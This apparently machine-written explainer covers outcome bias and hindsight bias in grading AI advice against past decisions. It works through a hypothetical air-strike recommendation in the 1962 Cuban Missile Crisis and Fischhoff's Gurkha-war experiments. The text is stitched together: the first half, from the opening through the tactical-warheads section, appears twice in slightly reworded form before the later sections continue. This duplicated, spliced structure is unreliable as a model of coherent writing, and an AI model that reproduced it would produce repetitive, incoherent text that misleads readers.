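# Outcome bias and hindsight when AI advice is graded against past decisions

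## How advice is graded against a past decision

Grading against a past decision tests an adviser on a choice that somebody has already had to make. The tester describes the situation as it stood at the time, asks the adviser what to do, and marks the reply. The adviser may be a person, but much of the current interest is in large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants), which governments have begun to explore for analysis and planning. Whoever marks the reply usually knows how the episode ended, and that knowledge shifts both the odds they assign to events and the marks they give to decisions. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

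### Why testers turn to past cases

An engineer can test code from an AI system by running it, but a president advised to blockade an island has no comparable test. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on advanced AI, raised this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He asked why officials should believe ChatGPT if they ask it how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that suit OpenAI. Shulman expects that society will need to do a lot of work on ways to test such advice, even once AI systems are good enough to give it.

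Advice is hard to grade because graders often lack what AI researchers call ground truth, an independent fact to check an answer against. According to *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, coding agents are so good partly because developers can easily find out what works. An earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), lists geopolitical strategy among the fields where feedback is usually weaker than in building technology.

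AI advice may be hardest to grade in foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states cannot beta-test during a crisis and that nobody can observe what would have happened had the leader chosen another option. Governments also pursue several goals at once, so deciding what counts as success is partly political. The two researchers screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluate AI in statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. Their search would have missed any classified work.

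A past crisis removes some of these obstacles. Because it is over, a bad recommendation hurts nobody. The archives are often open, and anyone can look up the result of at least one course of action. That known result is convenient for the tester, but it also causes most of the difficulty.

### The procedure

The steps run in this order:

1. The tester chooses a past decision, with a datable moment of choice and enough surviving documents to reconstruct it.
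2. The tester writes the case file. This is the description of the situation that the adviser and the grader both read, and it should contain only what people knew then.
3. The AI system reads the file and recommends a course of action, usually with reasons.
4. The tester fixes a standard. It can be an answer key, which is a recommendation that counts as right, or a rubric, which is a list of features that earn marks.
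5. The grader, who may be a person, a panel or another language model, compares the advice with the standard and gives a score.

Outcome-based grading scores advice by the results it led to or would have led to. Process-based grading scores the information, options, risks and reasoning behind the advice. A tester can combine the two, and Pozniak and Sania want criteria that cover both.

Forecasts are easier to grade than advice. In historical backtesting, a common practice in finance, a model makes predictions for a past period and the tester compares them with what happened. Advice often can't be checked this way, because the leader may have done something else. With language models, even backtesting can go wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) explains that the realised outcomes may already be in the training data, and that restricting the model to dated documents does not remove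 what its parameters hold. A model asked to advise on a past decision may therefore have learned the outcome in training, even if the case file stops a week before it.

### Soundness and outcome

The soundness of a decision is how good the choice was given what the decision-maker could know and what they valued at the time, and the outcome is what happened afterwards. Decision analysts consider this distinction basic. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote Ward Edwards, one of the founders of the field, who called a decision a bet and said that "evaluating it as good or not must depend on the stakes and the odds".

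Consider a traveller with a flight to catch and an airport that is an hour away in normal traffic.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound choice** | Leaves three hours ahead and catches the flight | Leaves three hours ahead, a crash closes the motorway, and the flight goes without her |
| **Unsound choice** | Leaves with no time to spare, the plane is late, and she catches it | Leaves with no time to spare, meets ordinary traffic, and misses it |

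A grader who knows only whether a traveller caught her flight would praise one who left too late but caught it because the plane was delayed, and fault one who left in good time but missed it because of a road crash. Over many trips, the results would distinguish careful travellers from careless ones fairly well, but on a single trip they may not.

Baron and Hershey's objection to judging a decision by its outcome applies only when the grader already has all the relevant information, because the outcome then adds nothing about the quality of the choice. Advice scored from a shared case file is meant to be such a case, since the adviser and the grader read the same pages. But if the grader does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decision-maker had warning of it.

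### Three ways the ending distorts judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely, or more foreseeable, after learning that it happened. In one form of it, creeping determinism, a reported outcome comes to seem nearly inevitable. The term comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that first measured the effect experimentally. Fischhoff distinguished it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Creeping determinism is not conscious, and the people in his experiments were largely unaware that learning the outcome had changed their estimates.

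Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had, including the odds. Baron and Hershey distinguish it from hindsight bias in a diagram with two paths from the outcome to the verdict on the decision. Hindsight bias runs through the judged probability, while outcome bias runs directly to the verdict.

The traveller example shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. If the grader hears about the closed motorway and remarks that the road was always likely to jam that day, she has revised the odds, which is hindsight bias. If she accepts that the chance of a closure was one in two hundred and agrees that nobody could have predicted it, but still marks the traveller down for missing the plane, she is showing outcome bias. Writing the odds into the case file prevents the first error but not the second.

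The basic way to measure these effects is the two-ending comparison. The experimenter writes two versions of a case, with the same file and advice but different endings, and gives each version to a separate, matched group of graders who use the same rubric. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would produce, the ending caused the difference.

To measure hindsight bias, the experimenter asks graders to estimate, from the file alone, how likely each ending was. A third group hears no ending and supplies the baseline. The bias is the average estimate for an event among graders told that it happened, minus the average among those told nothing. Creeping determinism shows up when estimates for the reported ending climb towards 100%. To measure outcome bias, the experimenter states the odds in the file, asks graders to mark the advice, and subtracts the average mark under the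 bad ending from the average under the good one. If the advice averages 7 out of 10 with a good ending and 5 with a bad one, the outcome bias is two points. Without stated odds, this difference would mix the two biases, because some graders would mark the advice down for ignoring a danger that the ending made look obvious.

It is safer to have separate groups read the two versions than to have one group read both. Baron and Hershey used the same raters throughout their first experiment, and many of them said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which shrinks the gap between the grades. The graders must also not know the real ending. Fischhoff chose episodes obscure enough for his subjects to believe whichever ending he supplied, including a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. This would not work with the Cuban Missile Crisis, at least not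 under its own name.

### An air strike on Cuba

In October 1962, American reconnaissance flights photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which his administration called a quarantine. After several dangerous days, the crisis ended without war when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

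Suppose a tester gives an AI system the file as it stood on 20 October, before Kennedy announced anything, and the system recommends an air strike on the missile sites. A grader will be tempted to give it a low mark. Some reasons for a low mark are good, but others come from knowing how the crisis ended, which can affect the grading at five or more points.

Bias can enter with the choice of case. *From Script to Stage* (2025), which simulated the crisis with language models, listed "traceable outcomes" among the advantages of picking it. That is a sensible reason for a simulation, but in a test of advice it favours episodes that are famous for how they ended, so the grader has already formed a verdict. The adviser may also know the ending, since *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers and models already know most real-world outcomes. A system that recommends the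 blockade may therefore be recalling what happened.

The wording of the file can reveal how the crisis ended. The intelligence estimate of 19 October on likely Soviet reactions is an obvious document to include, and Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* reproduces excerpts from it. But a modern introduction above the text describes the ending, so a tester who copies the whole page gives it away. Smaller leaks are easier to miss. On a George Washington University page about the crisis, the writer sums up the blockade with the words "His strategy proved successful", and a paraphrase could unintentionally carry that judgement into the file. Authentic papers can also leak information. In *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith*, Abbot Smith advised the head of the CIA on 22 October about how Moscow might answer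 an air strike, which is highly relevant. But he also predicted how soon the Soviets would test the quarantine, which reveals what Kennedy had decided. The choice of documents can be affected too. The published CIA collection has 62 documents for 16 to 28 October, and whoever chooses among them already knows the ending. Fischhoff found that people's sense of which facts mattered depended on the ending they had heard.

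Outcome bias and hindsight enter the grading most directly through the answer key. If the key for the Cuban missile crisis is "blockade", a model that recommends an air strike is wrong by definition, and the test measures agreement with Kennedy. That is a fair measure of soundness only if his choice was sound, which scholars still debate. The air strike was a serious option, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as the initial advice of Kennedy's own advisers. Some test designers avoid the problem by having no right answer. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), reviewers checked that the response options in each scenario were about equally reasonable, and the team compared the choices of seven models with one another. This shows which way a model leans, but not whether a leader should take its advice.

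A grader who uses a rubric instead of an answer key still has to judge the odds, such as how likely it was on 20 October that a strike would lead to a wider war. The analysts of 19 October gave no number. They expected the Soviet Union to retaliate outside Cuba but not to attack the United States. They also warned that Moscow might miscalculate, and that a series of actions and reactions could escalate to general war. They offered little encouragement for a blockade, since they expected the Soviets to press hard elsewhere to end it. In the minutes of a White House meeting, available as JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cited a newer estimate that the Russians would not force their ships through a blockade. He then listed the blockade's disadvantages, beginning with the time it would take. A grader has to turn this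 mixed material into probabilities while knowing that the blockade ended in peace, and that knowledge very likely makes the blockade's chances look better.

In the last step, assigning the mark, a grader who accepts the odds the tester supplied can still dock points from advice to strike because the crisis ended well without a strike. Nobody carried out the strike, so the grader knows how the rival option turned out, not the recommended one. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with monetary gambles, where people thought less of a choice when the option not taken had turned out well.

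### A mistake, or a fact that nobody had

What looks like the strongest argument against the air strike depends on a fact Kennedy's advisers did not know. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 98 tactical warheads that the Soviets shipped home in December 1962: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for the Luna rocket launcher and 6 bombs for aircraft. Some had come ashore only on the nights of 26 to 28 October. American intelligence detected none of them. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov disclosed that the weapons had been in Cuba at a conference in Havana in January 1992. *Small Missiles Heightened Peril in 1962 Cuban Crisis* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports that McNamara, who attended, said on his return that the United States and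 the Soviet Union had been much closer to nuclear conflict than people had realised.

A grader who writes "failed to consider the tactical warheads" has therefore marked the AI system down for lacking a fact that nobody advising Kennedy had, which is bad luck of the same kind as the closed motorway. Likewise, a system that is asked for advice as of 20 October and warns of 98 tactical warheads in Cuba deserves no credit for foresight, because it can only have got the number from its training data.

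Other omissions would be real mistakes. The case file should include the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an intelligence paper of 19 October. Its analysts found no working nuclear storage site, but they wrote that one must assume that nuclear weapons "could now be in Cuba", and they judged some of the medium-range missiles operational. An adviser who recommends bombing the sites without asking whether a missile might survive and be fired has overlooked this evidence. The analysts also noted refugee reports of FROG missiles, the American name for the Luna, but had no photographs to confirm them. I expect graders to differ on how much weight those reports deserved.

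## How advice is graded against a past decision

Grading against a past decision tests an adviser on a choice that somebody has already had to make. The tester describes the situation as it stood at the time, asks the adviser what to do, and grades the reply. The adviser may be a person, but much of the current interest is in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which governments have begun to explore for analysis and planning. Whoever grades the reply usually knows how the episode ended, and that knowledge changes both how likely they think events were and how they rate decisions. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

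### Why testers turn to past cases

An engineer can test code from an AI system by running it, but a president has no comparable way to test a recommendation to blockade an island. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on advanced AI, raised this problem in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If officials ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and it recommends rules that suit the company that built it, they need some reason to believe the advice. Shulman expects that society may need to do a lot of work on ways to test such advice, even once AI systems are good enough to give it.

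Grading advice is difficult because there is a shortage of what AI researchers call ground truth, an independent fact to check an answer against. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, coding agents are as good as they are partly because developers can easily find out what works. An earlier Forethought essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), lists geopolitical strategy among the fields where feedback is usually weaker than in building technology.

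Foreign policy may be the hardest case. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states cannot beta-test during a crisis and that nobody can observe what would have happened had the leader taken another option. Governments also pursue several goals at once, so deciding what counts as success is partly political. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 papers that evaluate AI in statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. There may also be classified work that such a search cannot reach.

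A past crisis removes some of these obstacles. It is over, so a bad recommendation hurts nobody. The archives are often open, and the result of at least one course of action is publicly known. Knowing that result is convenient for the tester, but it also causes most of the difficulty in grading the advice.

### The procedure

The steps run in this order:

1. The tester chooses a past decision, with a datable moment of choice and enough surviving documents to reconstruct it.
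2. The tester writes the case file. This is the description of the situation that the adviser and the grader both read, and it should contain only what people knew then.
3. The AI system reads the file and recommends a course of action, usually with reasons.
4. The tester fixes a standard. It can be an answer key, which is a recommendation that counts as right, or a rubric, which is a list of features that earn marks.
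5. The grader, who may be a person, a panel or another language model, compares the advice with the standard and gives a score.

Outcome-based grading scores advice by the results it led to, or would have led to. Process-based grading scores the information, options, risks and reasoning behind the advice. A tester can combine the two, and Pozniak and Sania want criteria that cover both.

Forecasts are easier to grade than advice. In historical backtesting, a common practice in finance, a model makes predictions for a past period and the tester compares them with what happened. Advice often can't be checked this way, because the leader may have done something else. Even backtesting goes wrong with language models. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) explains that the outcomes may already be in the training data, and that restricting the model to dated documents does not remove what its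 parameters hold. A model asked for advice on a past decision can therefore have learned the outcome in training, even if its case file stops a week before that outcome.

### Soundness and outcome

The soundness of a decision is how good the choice was, given what the decision-maker could know and what they valued at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Decision analysts consider this distinction basic. Ward Edwards, a pioneer of decision research, called a decision a bet and held that "evaluating it as good or not must depend on the stakes and the odds" (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*).

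Consider a traveller with a flight to catch and an airport that is an hour away in normal traffic.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound choice | Leaves three hours ahead and catches the flight | Leaves three hours ahead, a crash closes the motorway, and the flight goes without her |
| Unsound choice | Leaves with no time to spare, the plane is late, and she catches it | Leaves with no time to spare, meets ordinary traffic, and misses it |

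A grader who knows only whether a traveller caught her flight would praise one who made it because the plane was late and fault one who missed it because of a crash on the road. Over many trips, the results would separate careful travellers from careless ones fairly well, but the result of a single trip may not.

Baron and Hershey accept that a grader can learn from results when the grader does not know what the decision-maker knew. A disaster, for example, is some evidence that the decision-maker had warning of it. They object to using the outcome when the grader already has all the relevant information, because it then adds nothing about the quality of the choice. Their objection should apply to advice scored from a shared case file, since the adviser and the grader read the same pages.

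### Three ways the ending distorts judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely, or more foreseeable, after learning that it happened. Creeping determinism is the form in which a reported outcome comes to seem nearly inevitable. The term comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Fischhoff's 1975 paper. He distinguished it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Creeping determinism happens without the judge noticing, and the people in his experiments were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had changed their estimates.

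Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias. It means rating a decision by its result even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had, including the odds. In Baron and Hershey's diagram, hindsight bias runs from the outcome to the judged probability and then to the verdict on the decision, while outcome bias runs directly from the outcome to the verdict.

In the traveller's case, suppose the grader hears about the closed motorway and remarks that the road was always likely to jam that day. She has revised the odds, which is hindsight bias. Suppose instead that she accepts that a closure had a one-in-two-hundred chance and that nobody could have predicted it, but still marks the traveller down for missing the plane. That is outcome bias, because the result has lowered her mark without changing her view of the odds. Writing the odds into a test's case file prevents the first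 bias but not the second.

The basic way to measure outcome bias and hindsight in grading is the two-ending comparison. The experimenter writes two versions of a case that differ only in how it ended, and gives each version to a separate, matched group of graders. Both groups see the same file and advice and use the same rubric. If their average scores differ by more than chance would produce, the ending caused the difference.

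Experimenters measure hindsight bias and outcome bias differently. For hindsight bias, graders estimate how likely each ending was, judging from the file alone, and a third group that hears no ending supplies the baseline. The bias is the average estimate among those who heard that an event happened minus the average among those who heard no ending. Creeping determinism shows up when estimates for the reported ending climb towards 100%. For outcome bias, the experimenter states the odds in the file, asks graders to mark the advice, and subtracts the average mark under the bad ending from the average under the good one. If the advice earns 7 out of 10 with a good ending and 5 with a bad one, the outcome bias is two points. Without stated odds, the same subtraction would mix the two biases, since some graders would mark the advice down for ignoring a danger that now looked obvious.

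It is safer to have separate groups read the two versions than to have one group read both. Baron and Hershey used the same raters throughout their first experiment, and many of them said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which shrinks the gap between the ratings of the two versions. The graders must also not know the real ending. Fischhoff chose episodes obscure enough for his subjects to believe whichever ending he supplied, including a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. This would not work with the Cuban Missile Crisis under its own name, because its ending is too well known.

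### An air strike on Cuba

In October 1962, American reconnaissance flights photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which his administration called a quarantine. After several dangerous days, the crisis ended without war when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

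Suppose a tester gives an AI system the file as it stood on 20 October, before Kennedy announced anything, and the system recommends an air strike on the missile sites. A grader will be inclined to give it a low mark. Some reasons for a low mark are good, but others come from knowing how the crisis ended, which can affect the grade in at least five ways.

Bias can enter with the choice of case. In *From Script to Stage* (2025), a team simulating the crisis with language models listed "traceable outcomes" among the advantages of picking it. That is a sensible reason for a simulation, but in a test of advice it favours episodes that are famous for how they ended, so graders already have a verdict in mind. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes the general problem that researchers and models alike already know most real-world outcomes. A system that recommends the blockade may therefore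 be remembering it.

The next concern is the file's wording, which can reveal the outcome. The intelligence estimate of 19 October on likely Soviet reactions is an obvious document to include, and Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* reproduces excerpts from it. A modern introduction above the text describes how the crisis ended, so a tester who copies the whole page includes the outcome in the file. Smaller leaks are easier to miss. On a George Washington University page about the crisis, the writer sums up the blockade as "His strategy proved successful", and a paraphrase could unintentionally carry that judgement into a file.

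Authentic papers can also reveal the decision. In *Memorandum from Acting Director of the Office of National Estimates Smith*, Abbot Smith advised the head of the CIA on 22 October about how Moscow might respond to an air strike. His advice is highly relevant, but the memorandum also predicts how soon the Soviets would test the quarantine, which reveals what Kennedy had decided. Selecting the papers can introduce hindsight too. The published CIA collection has 62 numbered documents for 16 to 28 October, and whoever chooses among them already knows the outcome. Fischhoff found that people's sense of which facts mattered depended on the outcome they had been told.

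Outcome bias and hindsight enter most directly through the answer key. If the key for the Cuban missile crisis is "blockade", an air strike is wrong by definition, and the test measures agreement with Kennedy. That is a fair measure of soundness only if his choice was sound, which scholars still debate. The air strike was also a serious option, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as the initial advice of Kennedy's own advisers. Some test designers avoid the problem by comparing models with one another. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), reviewers checked that the response options in each scenario were about equally reasonable, and the team compared the choices of seven models. This shows which way a model leans, but not whether a leader should take its advice.

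Even if a tester replaces the answer key with a rubric, the grader still has to judge the odds, such as how likely it was on 20 October that a strike would lead to a wider war. In their 19 October assessment, the analysts gave no number. They did not believe that the Soviet Union would attack the United States in response to a strike, but they expected it to retaliate outside Cuba. They also warned that Moscow might miscalculate, and that a series of actions and reactions could escalate to general war. If the United States imposed a blockade instead, they expected the Soviets to press hard elsewhere to end it.

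Opinion was still changing at the National Security Council meeting recorded in *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026). The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cited a newer estimate that the Russians would not force their ships through a blockade, then listed the blockade's disadvantages, beginning with the time it would take. A grader has to turn this mixed material into probabilities while knowing that the blockade ended in peace, and that knowledge very likely makes the blockade's chances look better.

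Outcome bias can also affect the last step, the mark itself. Even when the tester has supplied the odds and the grader accepts them, the grader can take points off advice to strike because the crisis ended well without a strike. Nobody carried out the strike, so the grader knows only how the alternative turned out. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with monetary gambles, where people thought less of a choice when the option not taken had turned out well.

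### A mistake, or a fact that nobody had

The most alarming argument against the air strike is that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against an invasion, which Kennedy's advisers did not know. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads that the Soviets shipped home that December: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for the Luna rocket launcher and 6 bombs for aircraft. Some came ashore only on the nights of 26 to 28 October. American intelligence detected none of the warheads. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov disclosed their presence at a conference in Havana in January 1992. McNamara, who attended, said on his return that the two countries had been much closer to nuclear conflict than people had realised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Small Missiles Heightened Peril in 1962 Cuban Crisis* (1992).

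A grader who writes "failed to consider the tactical warheads" has therefore marked the AI system down for lacking a fact that nobody advising Kennedy had. This is bad luck, like the closed motorway. Likewise, a system that warns of 98 tactical warheads in a file dated 20 October deserves no credit for foresight, because it can only have got the number from its training data.

Other omissions would be real mistakes. The case file should include the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an intelligence paper of 19 October. Its analysts found no working nuclear storage site, but they wrote that one must assume that nuclear weapons "could now be in Cuba", and they judged some of the medium-range missiles operational. An adviser who recommends bombing the sites without asking whether the Soviets might fire a surviving missile has overlooked evidence in the file.

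The analysts also noted refugee reports of FROG missiles, the American name for the Luna, which photographs had not confirmed. Careful graders could differ on how much weight those reports deserved on 19 October. By 25 October American planners had photographs of the launcher, which could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, but they still discounted the possibility that tactical nuclear warheads were on the island. A grader may fairly fault that judgement, because the planners had the evidence at the time.

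Even the facts that came out in 1992 do not settle what a strike would have led to. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the Soviets would probably have responded with a nuclear attack on the American base at Guantánamo Bay, and that commanders in Cuba did not need Moscow's permission. The National Security Archive describes considerable debate about whether they needed it. The order giving local commanders that authority survives only as an unsigned draft, Gribkov said that the defence minister gave it orally, and on 27 October Moscow categorically forbade them to use the weapons without its order. The Archive concludes, though, that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical weapons if American troops had landed. The AI system in the example recommended bombing the missile sites, not landing troops, so an answer key that lists the strike as the option that would have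 led to nuclear war relies on a claim that nobody has established.

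## How knowing the ending changes the judged odds

Someone grading advice on the Cuban crisis has to estimate how likely a wider war looked on 20 October 1962, already knowing that none came. Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome changes such estimates. For his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, he ran three experiments on students in Israel, using the same four short passages in each.

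### One war, four endings

In Experiment 1, each student read a passage of about 150 words. One passage described the opening of the British campaign against the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains and struggled to find the enemy in the mountains. Their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after several defeats.

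Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with a final sentence that reported an ending as fact: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with no peace settlement, or a stalemate with one. The British won the real war, so three of these four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage, and rated on a seven-point scale how much each of its 12 facts had mattered to the result.

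Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average. Students who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. In symbols, the bias is:

shift = p₁ − p₀

Here p₀ is the average estimate without an ending, and p₁ is the average among readers of that ending. For the British victory the shift is 57.2 − 33.8 = 23.4 percentage points. The false endings also raised the estimates:

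| Ending | Readers with no ending (p₀) | Readers who learned of this ending (p₁) | Shift in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 | 2.6 |

The last column uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The judged odds of a British victory rose from 0.338 ÷ 0.662, or 0.51, to 0.572 ÷ 0.428, or 1.34, which is 2.6 times as high. Odds are useful here because a rise of ten percentage points means much more for an event that started at 5% than for one that started at 50%.

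The British victory overstates the typical effect, since no other ending in the experiment produced so large a shift. Fischhoff ran the design six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two case histories from psychotherapy. Each run had four endings, which gave him 24 comparisons. Being told an ending raised its judged probability in all 24, and on average roughly doubled its odds. Of these increases, 22 were statistically significant on their own. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, less than half the British figure, and the smallest was 3.6.

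Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%. The less likely an ending seemed to readers who had not been told what happened, the more learning of it multiplied its judged odds. This matters when AI advice is tested on past crises, because a tester is likely to choose one that surprised people.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read no ending rated the importance of the British officers' hard-won caution at 4.28 out of 7. Those who read that the British had won rated it 5.78, presumably because it now explained the victory, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff found that ratings depended on the reported ending for every passage, but the pattern is not always easy to interpret. The rating for the Gurkhas' bravery and favourable terrain fell from 5.50 to 4.61 among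 students who believed that the British had won, as one would expect. It fell further, to 4.11, among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won, though they had the most reason to stress these facts. Each group had only about 16 students, so single ratings are noisy.

### Trying to set the ending aside

A grader who tries to disregard the result may still be influenced by it. In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with endings and told them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher average probability than readers who saw no ending. The average gap was 9.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 10.8 points in Experiment 1.

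Their ratings of the facts followed the same pattern. Students trying to ignore a British victory still believed they would have noticed the importance of the officers' caution, while those trying to ignore a Gurkha victory believed they would have seen how little it mattered.

Experiment 3 comes closest to the grader's task because it was about other people's judgments. Fischhoff asked 94 students, only some of whom knew an ending, to guess how students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered. Guessers who knew an ending gave higher estimates of the odds the other students had assigned to it than uninformed guessers did in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. For the Gurkha victory, guessers who believed it had happened put the other students' estimate at 42.6%, against 24.5% from guessers with no ending.

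Experiment 2 is weaker evidence than Experiment 3. Fischhoff took its baseline from the students of Experiment 1, so students were not randomly assigned to either the baseline or the groups that tried to ignore an ending. In Experiment 3, the baseline group came from the same class as the others. The effect also barely appeared for the Gurkha war in Experiment 2. Students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8% chance, against a baseline of 29.4%, and for two of the other endings the estimate fell slightly below the baseline. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. These weaknesses matter because the later replications repeated Experiment 2.

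Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If she learns that they won a fifth, she may properly raise her estimate of their chances, and simple counting would take it from two in four (50%) to three in five (60%). For a war that happens only once, nobody can say what the true odds were. Fischhoff says the only provably wrong estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s is 100%.

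Experiment 1 alone therefore cannot prove that the students were wrong to revise the odds. Experiments 2 and 3 are stronger evidence because students had to say what people estimate when they do not know the ending, and their answers could be checked. Students who knew the ending erred in a predictable direction. A grader who scores soundness needs the same estimate.

### Why the ending comes to look likely

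Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people fit a result into what they already know as soon as they hear it. They do this so naturally that they don't notice, and they cannot undo it afterwards. He compares looking back from a known result to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost. In *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974), a report on the same research, he suggests that this could happen in two ways. People may first feel that the result was bound to happen and then adjust the evidence to agree, or they may first reinterpret the evidence so that the result seems to follow from it. He thought that both might happen.

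In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias and link each to different causes.

| Form | What the person comes to believe | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | Poor recall of the earlier estimate, and new knowledge that strengthens matching memories |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | A causal story that explains the result |
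| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | The ease of explaining the result, and the wish for order and self-esteem |

Memory distortion can only affect people who made an earlier estimate. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A historian who wrote a forecast during a crisis might make this mistake years later, but most graders never made a forecast.

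The underlying process may still affect those graders. According to Roese and Vohs, new information strengthens the memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive. They cite an experiment by Therese Louie in which people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen, and the thoughts that came to mind mostly agreed with the result they had heard. Some of this may be a side effect of useful learning. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found that people misremembered their estimates for some objects after learning the true values of others of the same kind, but their estimates for new objects improved. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate that work.

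An outcome seems more inevitable when people have a good explanation for it, and Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows with the coherence of that explanation. They draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes to explain why stories about the past mislead. People looking ahead can accept that many causes may lead to many results, but when they look back, they search for what produced the one result that occurred, which leaves little room for chance.

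A surprising outcome can increase or reduce hindsight bias. People look for an explanation when a result is unexpected, and if they find one that resolves the surprise, the bias can be greater than for an ordinary result. If they find none, they may remain surprised. The peaceful end of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis surprised people who lived through it, but historians have since offered many explanations for it. A grader who has read them may see that end as likely.

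Imagining an alternative can either reduce or increase hindsight bias. Thinking that a match could have gone the other way tends to reduce it, but thinking that the player would have won if she had trained harder can increase it, because that supplies a cause for the defeat.

Foreseeability concerns the judge's confidence in her own ability to predict. People tend to mistake the ease of explaining something for evidence that it was predictable. In several experiments, participants gave either two or ten reasons why an event happened. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, apparently because ten reasons were hard to find and the difficulty made the event seem less obvious. The effect vanished when experimenters encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

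Motives also affect how foreseeable people judge an outcome to be. Some studies found less hindsight bias after bad results and others found more. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over the events claim that nobody could have seen the failure coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders, as graders usually are, have no blame to avoid and gain by seeming knowledgeable, so they say that they saw it coming.

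The three forms overlap, and Roese and Vohs call the evidence for separating them sparse. Inevitability and foreseeability matter most in grading. Inevitability changes the odds the grader assigns, and foreseeability leads her to fault the adviser for missing what she believes she would have seen.

### How well the finding has held up

Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 scholarly papers that deal with hindsight bias, on subjects that include medical diagnosis, labour disputes, auditing and terrorist attacks. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found it in many kinds of experimental and real settings. So many positive findings make it unlikely that the effect is imaginary, but they are weaker evidence of its size.

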